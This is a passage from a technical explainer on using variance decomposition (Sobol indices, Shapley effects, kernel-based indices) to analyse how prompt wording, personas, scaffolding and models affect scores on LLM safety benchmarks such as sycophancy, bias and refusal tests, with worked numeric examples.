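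Most of the setup's effect on scores depends on the benchmark, the model or both. Map-reduce lowered scores by about 19 points on TruthfulQA and eight on BBQ, but raised them by about seven on the refusal benchmark. For DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, the best and worst setups were 47.5 points apart.

Effects can also cancel across benchmarks within one model. Llama 4's overall safety rate rose by just 0.9 points under map-reduce, because losses on other benchmarks offset most of its gain on sycophancy. The setup explains 0.1% of the variance in Llama 4's answers and 2.5% in Opus's. Yet on a typical benchmark, the gap between the best and worst setups was almost as large for Llama 4 (13.6 points) as for Opus (16.2 points). So testers may have to analyse each benchmark separately, as well as each model.

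The propensity study has a similar problem, because its main regressions estimate one effect for each factor across all the environments they pool. Järviniemi and colleagues were surprised that strategic factors accounted for very different shares of behaviour in the chip-purchase and message-suppression scenarios, even though the two have similar themes and structures. An average effect works reasonably well for goals and goal conflicts, because their clear effects nearly always went in the same direction, but not for filler, because its effect depended on the model's developer.

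An average effect can hide more variation on one score than on another, even when both scores are for the same replies. In the creativity study by Haase and colleagues, the model–prompt interaction was larger than the average effect of the prompt for the number of ideas, but much smaller than that effect for originality.

### Interactions with the item

The multi-agent setup, which includes a critic, lowered the pooled safety rate by only 0.8 points, but its effect on the bias benchmark depended on the type of question. When the passage didn't contain the answer, and the correct response was that it couldn't be determined, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. When the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

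The critic may have pushed models towards "cannot be determined" even when the passage was clear, as stronger instructions to check for bias did in a separate experiment by Gringras. Testing only the ambiguous questions would have made the critic look helpful.

Wording can interact with individual questions without any such pattern. In Messing's MMLU data, this interaction had nearly four times the variance of wording alone. It hardly affects an average over 200 questions, but its full variance remains when a tester wants to know which questions a model gets wrong.

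*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* gives some of the clearest numbers on this kind of cancelling, from an ANOVA of code-correctness probes. The outcome is how often a probe picks the correct program out of four, which may not vary in the same way as behaviour. Of the ANOVA's 63 terms, the six for single factors explain only about 30% of the variance. The remaining 70% or so comes from interactions, plus a little noise from how the data were split.

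One factor is where the probe reads the activations, either at the last token or averaged over the whole program. This location alone explains under 1% of the variance, but its interaction with the benchmark explains 12%, and a three-way interaction with the benchmark and the test prompt explains another 11%. For one type of probe, averaging gave 71–77% accuracy on BigCodeBench, compared with 48–54% at the last token, while on HumanEval averaging gave 50–64% and the last token gave 65–75%. These opposite effects cancel when the benchmarks are pooled. Analysing the benchmarks separately raised the location's own share to 20% on BigCodeBench and 6% on HumanEval.

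The 70% figure shouldn't be applied to prompts in general, because the six factors include the benchmark and the model. Many of the interactions in the scaffolding study also involved one of these two. Lauziere et al. and Boix-Adsera and Tessler analysed one model and one question at a time, so their figures can't include interactions with the model or the question.

### What counts as a factor

The largest interaction in the probe study, accounting for 15% of the variation, is between the prompt used to build the probe and the prompt used to test it. Some probes did much better when the two prompts matched. One type of probe, when built with a prompt that mentions correctness, was 63–69% accurate if the test prompt also mentioned it and 37–55% accurate if it didn't. Part of this interaction would have been a main effect if the study had treated whether the prompts matched as a factor.

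For the cancer questions of Kouzy and colleagues, the interaction's share also depends on how the factors are defined. If the four combinations of treatment type and question slant are weighted equally, treatment type explains 6% of the variance between their rates of unsafe conversations, slant explains 18% and the interaction explains 76%. This interaction is the difference between beliefs that fit the evidence and beliefs that don't, which was the study's main comparison. If that difference is treated as a factor, the 76% is its first-order share.

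Both descriptions are valid, but a large interaction can be a sign that the tester varied the components of the factor that matters instead of the factor itself. Choosing better factors may make the result much easier to explain.

### Finding interactions with total indices

When there are too many configurations to run them all, a tester can still detect a factor's interactions from the gap between its total and first-order indices, $T_j - S_j$. The gap includes the factor's interactions with any number of other factors, and the tester doesn't have to choose in advance which interactions to look for, as they would with a regression.

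The gaps also limit where the interactions can be. An interaction between two factors counts towards both of their gaps, so it can't be larger than the smaller one. In the invented sycophancy test, the gaps are 0.31 for framing, 0.39 for persona and 0.08 for order. Order's interaction with persona therefore can't exceed 0.08. If the tester also knows that there is no three-way interaction, the three gaps determine every pair. The interaction between framing and persona, for example, is

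$$\frac{0.31 + 0.39 - 0.08}{2} = 0.31$$

With more factors, there are more pairs than gaps, so this no longer works. The tester can instead use the gaps to choose two or three suspicious factors and cross them fully in a follow-up experiment, with enough calls to correct for sampling noise.

A total index covers only the factors that the design varies. If the tester averages the scores of Opus and Llama 4 before calculating the indices, neither the setup's first-order index nor its total index will reflect the models' 35.6-point disagreement. To detect it, the tester has to include the model as a factor, or calculate the indices for each model separately and compare the direction of the effects as well as their size.

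## When do the indices mislead, and what can replace them?

### Weights that don't match real use

The original shares in the invented sycophancy test assume that users phrase a false claim as a question half the time. Suppose that 90% of users state it with conviction instead. The eight rates stay the same, but the shares change:

| Term | Conviction in 50% of cases | Conviction in 90% of cases |
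|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Persona | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Framing × persona | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Persona × order | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Framing loses share because a factor that rarely changes produces little variation. With 90% of the weight on one level, the multiplier $w(1-w)$ in its variance is 0.09, compared with 0.25 under equal weights. Persona gains share because most users now speak with conviction, and among them claiming expertise raises the rate by 26 points. Among users who ask a question, it lowers the rate by 6 points.

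Both columns are correct, for different purposes. Weights from real use show a company how much the rate varies across its customers' conversations. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows how often each level occurs, or when the tester wants to compare the levels themselves. Real-use weights have a weakness in safety testing, because a rare level contributes little variance even though a malicious user can choose it every time.

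Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, search for the change in weights that would alter an index most, rather than comparing a few chosen sets of weights. They tried this on a pollutant-spread simulation with nine uncertain inputs. Source strength had the largest total index under the original weights but only the fifth largest under one of the alternatives.

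Reweighting existing runs makes the estimates less precise, and it can't supply results for a level the tester never ran. If a tester sampled both framings equally and then gives conviction a weight of 90%, each run with conviction counts 1.8 times and each run with a question counts 0.2 times. The weighted sample is then about as informative as an unweighted sample 61% as large. Reweighting six two-level factors this way would reduce that figure to about 5%. Hart and Gremaud therefore reject any reweighting that raises the standard error too much, and suggest a limit of 1.5 times the original.

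### Factors that depend on each other

Changing the weights of one factor at a time keeps the factors independent, but in real conversations they often aren't. Suppose that framing (F) and persona (P) don't interact and that the rate is 0.30 + 0.10F + 0.05P. Suppose also that half of users say they are experts, and that 80% of these users phrase the claim in their prompt as a question, while 80% of the other users state it with conviction.

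Claiming expertise raises the rate by 10 points under either framing. Yet the average rate is 0.29 for experts and 0.31 for everyone else, because experts mostly use the framing that produces less sycophancy. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = 0.0100 + 0.0025 - 0.0060 = 0.0065$$

The first two terms are the variances of the framing and persona effects. The third is twice their covariance, which is negative because the two effects tend to offset each other. Framing's own variance can therefore exceed the total, and here it is 154% of it. If we assign half of the covariance term to each factor, framing's share is 108% and persona's is −8%.

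Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, separate a term's *structural* contribution, which is its own variance, from its *correlative* contribution, which is its covariance with other terms. They prove that the terms are unique if no set of factors completely determines another and the dependence between factors isn't too strong. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, object to using the sum of the two contributions to measure importance. The sum can be negative for a factor that has an effect, which would rank that factor below one with no effect and a score of zero.

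Impossible combinations cause a different problem. Imagine a test in English and Welsh with two personas: a user who gives no background and a user who says they speak only English. The second persona makes no sense in Welsh, which leaves three combinations:

| Language | Persona | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | No background | 0.20 |
| English | Speaks only English | 0.50 |
| Welsh | No background | 0.20 |

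The persona might raise the rate by 30 points in any language, or only in English. The three rates fit both explanations, and more data from the three possible combinations can't settle which is right. If the missing rate were 0.50 and all four combinations had equal weight, persona would explain all of the variance. If the missing rate were 0.20, persona, language and their interaction would each explain a third.

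Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give formulas for the decomposition when factors have unordered levels and any pattern of dependence. The decomposition is unique if every combination of levels can occur. Otherwise, they favour the one with as few high-order interactions as possible. This convention is sensible, but the data can't confirm it. Calculating every term exactly is practical only up to about 10,000 configurations.

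The tester can often design the evaluation so that the factors are independent. Even if experts rarely speak with conviction in real use, the tester can write that prompt as often as any other. When a combination is impossible, the tester can analyse each language separately or treat the three possible combinations as levels of one larger factor. Iooss and Prieur (2017) point out in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that grouping dependent factors has a drawback, because it gives a share for the group but none for each factor inside it.

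### Shapley effects

*Shapley effects* divide the variance among individual factors even when the factors are dependent. They use a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Let $V(u)$ be the share of variance that someone could explain by knowing only the factors in the set $u$:

$$V(u) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[f \mid x_u])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The Shapley effect of factor $j$ is the average rise in $V$ when $j$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the factors can be revealed one by one. Art Owen proposed this measure for independent factors in 2014. Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum extended it to dependent factors in 2016 and named it the Shapley effect. The strategic share that Järviniemi and colleagues calculated is the same kind of average, applied to log-likelihood.

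With independent factors, each factor gets its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of. In the original invented test, framing gets 0.49 + 0.31/2 = 0.64, persona gets 0.32 and order gets 0.04. Unlike total indices, these values add up to 1.

In the language example, give the three possible combinations equal weight. Knowing the persona explains all of the variance. Knowing only the language explains 25%, because a message in Welsh rules out the persona with the higher rate. The calculation then runs:

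| Order of revealing | Rise from persona | Rise from language |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, then language | 1.00 | 0 |
| Language, then persona | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average (Shapley effect) | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The first-order indices here are 1.00 and 0.25, which add up to more than 1. The Shapley effects add up to 1, but they still assign 12.5% to language, although switching from English to Welsh changes nothing in the only comparison the tester can make. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes a different sharing rule that assigns zero to a factor like this one. That rule suits someone who wants to know what changes the rate, while Shapley effects make more sense for predicting the rate when the language is known and the persona isn't.

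*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) mentions another limit, which is that a Shapley effect mixes interaction with dependence. A factor could get the same score whether it changes the effect of another factor or tends to occur with that factor.

An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs $V$ for every set of factors, or 4,095 sets for 12 factors. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) samples random orders instead and needs $d+1$ runs for each, or 13,000 runs for 12 factors and 1,000 orders. That is slightly fewer than pick-freeze needs with 1,000 rows, though sampling noise biases these estimates too. When factors are dependent, the tester must also draw the unknown factors from the combinations that occur with the known ones. This is easy with a list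 of allowed combinations and their weights, but hard when the weights come from chat logs that contain only a few examples of some combinations.

### Rare but dangerous behaviour

A change from 0% to 1% adds very little variance, only 0.01² / 4 = 0.000025 if both levels have equal weight. A factor that added one percentage point to every rate in the invented test would explain about 0.1% of the variance. But if the behaviour is helping someone to build a weapon, the rise from 0% to 1% means 10,000 more cases per million conversations, and it may be the most important result in the test.

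Other measures handle this differently. The table applies them to a factor that raises a rate from 0.01% to 1% and to one that raises a rate from 40% to 50%, again with equal weights.

| Measure | 0.01% to 1% | 40% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.00002 | 0.0025 |
| Odds ratio | 101 | 1.5 |
| Highest rate | 1% | 50% |
| Extra cases per million calls | 9,900 | 100,000 |

The *odds ratio* ranks the rare behaviour first, but it ignores how common the behaviour is. A rise from 0.0001% to 0.01% also has an odds ratio of about 100, though it adds only 99 cases per million. If the lower rate is zero, the ratio is infinite. A tester should therefore report both rates alongside the ratio.

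The *worst-case rate*, the highest rate in any configuration, suits a tester who expects people to look for the weakest point. However, chance can inflate the highest observed rate. If all 729 configurations of the six-factor test had a true rate of 0.1% and each got 50 calls, the highest observed rate would almost certainly be 2% or 4%. Rerunning the worst configurations with fresh calls would correct this, but there may still be a worse configuration that nobody has tried.

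Engineers who study failures have a related method. They replace the output with a 1 if the system fails and a 0 if it doesn't, then calculate Sobol indices for that score. Monteiro and colleagues review a formula that needs only a sample of failures, the overall failure rate and the weights of the inputs. For a factor with separate levels, it becomes

$$S_j = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_a w_a\left(\frac{q_a}{w_a} - 1\right)^2$$

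Here $p$ is the overall failure rate, $w_a$ is the share of all calls at level $a$, and $q_a$ is the share of failures at that level. For the factor that raises the rate from 0% to 1%, $p$ is 0.005 and every failure occurs at one level. The sum is 1, the largest possible value for two equally weighted levels, but the multiplier in front reduces the index to 0.005. For a rare behaviour, the sum or the list of $q_a$ values is more useful than the index.

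Collecting the failures takes many runs. Monteiro and colleagues' rule of thumb is that estimating a probability of 0.1% to within about 10% takes 100,000 random runs. Methods that steer the sampling towards failures need fewer. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) applies Shapley effects to failures when the inputs are correlated.

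### Changes that leave the average alone

A factor can also change how a graded score varies without changing its average. Suppose a judge rates the harm in each reply from 0 to 10. With one system prompt, every reply scores 2, while with another, 80% of replies score 0 and 20% score 10. Both averages are 2, so the system prompt has first-order and total indices of zero, even though only the second prompt produces replies with the maximum harm score.

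*Moment-independent* indices compare whole distributions instead of averages. Emanuele Borgonovo introduced the best-known one in 2007. For scores with separate values, it is

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}_{x_j}\Big[\sum_y \big|P(y) - P(y \mid x_j)\big|\Big]$$

This is the average amount of probability that moves when someone learns the level of factor $j$. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.5, the highest possible value for a factor with two equally weighted levels.

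The index doesn't solve the problem of rare yes-or-no behaviours, because their rate already describes the whole distribution. A rise from 0% to 1% gives a $\delta$ of just 0.005. Sampling noise also inflates estimates of $\delta$, as it does for total indices.

Borgonovo's index has a further weakness, which Da Veiga (2021) identifies in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*. The index isn't based on a functional ANOVA decomposition, so subtracting two factors' individual indices from their joint index doesn't necessarily give their interaction. It also lacks a natural total, like the total variance, by which the values could be divided to give shares.

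### Replies that aren't numbers

Da Veiga's alternative keeps the decomposition and also works for text. It requires a *kernel*, a function $k$ that measures the similarity between two outputs and meets certain mathematical conditions. One example for text is the cosine similarity between the replies' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent each reply's meaning.

Adapted to replies that vary at random, the first-order index for one item is

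$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{E}[k(Y,Y') \mid \text{same level of } j] - \mathrm{E}[k(Y,Y')]}{\mathrm{E}[k(Y,Y') \mid \text{same configuration}] - \mathrm{E}[k(Y,Y')]}$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are two separate replies. Suppose that two randomly chosen replies have an average similarity of 0.60, two replies to the same persona have 0.66, and two replies to an identical prompt have 0.80. Persona then explains 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of the variation between configurations. If the replies are numbers and $k$ multiplies them together, the formula gives the ordinary first-order Sobol index.

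The kernel determines which differences the index can detect. Cosine similarity detects a change in the average embedding, but not a change that only makes replies more varied. Da Veiga explains that *characteristic* kernels can distinguish any two distributions, although detecting a small difference may take many replies.

A related measure, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), uses one kernel for the factors and another for the outputs to measure how far the two are from being independent. If the factors are independent of each other and each has a suitable kernel, HSIC also splits into first-order and interaction terms. *Kernel-based sensitivity analysis for (excursion) sets* (2023) and *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Spatial Sets* (2026) use such indices for simulations that output a region instead of a number. *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis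 of models* (2026) defines versions of the indices for correlated inputs. These versions always lie between 0 and 1, but the first-order index includes effects that come from correlation.

Other methods also use distances, like the Wasserstein shares in the personality study. Rauba and colleagues replace one word of a prompt with words of similar meaning, collect several replies to each version and compare their embeddings. Their measure, the *energy distance*, is based on how much further apart replies to different versions are than replies to the same version. A significance test checks whether chance could explain the difference. The method shows which words matter in one prompt, but it doesn't give shares of variance because it changes one word at a time from a single starting prompt.

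Any fault in the similarity measure affects all of these indices. Rauba and colleagues use embeddings so that "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" and "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" count as nearly the same. But an embedding might place a refusal close to a harmful answer because both discuss the same chemical, or place two identical recommendations far apart because one is in Welsh. In the second case, language would appear to explain much of the variation even if the advice never changed. Before using an embedding, a tester should check it on pairs of replies that people have judged to be the same or different.

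### Factors that nobody varied

If every prompt in a test uses the same persona, persona explains none of the variance by construction. A published decomposition therefore can't show whether a factor it left out matters.

The level at which a factor is held constant also affects the shares of the other factors. In the invented test, if no user states a background, framing explains 20% of the variance and option order 80%. If every user claims expertise, framing explains 95% and option order 5%. A tester who never varied persona could get either result and would have no way to know that persona mattered.

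Schwager and colleagues report that they held constant the placement of the persona (system prompt or user message) and the order of the answer options (low to high or high to low). Listing such features helps readers see which questions a decomposition leaves open.

The choice of model is also a factor, and many studies hold it constant. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), changing the persona format greatly altered GPT-5.2's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but shifted another model's by only 1 point. A study of either model alone would have been misleading about how much the format matters in general.

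No test can vary everything. A partial remedy is to run a small screening experiment over many features, including ones that seem trivial, before choosing which to study in detail. Ye and colleagues propose matching the amount of checking to the claim, with modest checks for a result that only suggests a hypothesis, more for an explanation of why something happens, and the most for policy advice.

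### Causes and mechanisms

When a tester sets the factors independently of one another, differences between a factor's levels can be read causally. For example, a difference between personas means that changing the persona changes the rate in that test. Differences in chat logs don't support the same conclusion. In the earlier example with dependent factors, experts had a slightly lower sycophancy rate than other users, even though claiming expertise raised the rate under both framings.

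Even in a controlled test, the index doesn't show why the persona matters. A model might defer to authority or respond to the technical vocabulary that comes with the expert persona. The extra sentence about the user's background might also move the false claim further from the model's instructions. Each of these could produce the same eight rates, and therefore the same indices.

A tester can separate some of these explanations by splitting the factor. One version of the prompt could state a medical degree in plain language, another could use medical vocabulary without mentioning a degree, and a third could add an equally long sentence about gardening. If only the stated degree raises the rate, vocabulary and length are unlikely explanations. But "defers to authority" would still only describe the behaviour, which several processes inside the model could produce.

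Ye and colleagues describe a similar gap in simulations of social media. Groups of like-minded agents may form in every run, while their members change from one run to the next. The overall pattern is then stable, but it isn't yet reliable evidence for any particular explanation of how the groups form.

Finding the process inside a model that produces a behaviour requires experiments on the model's internals. Arora and colleagues, for example, removed an interaction from the activations and measured the loss of accuracy. But removing a component can also disrupt processes unrelated to the behaviour, and a result from one kind of prompt may not hold for another.
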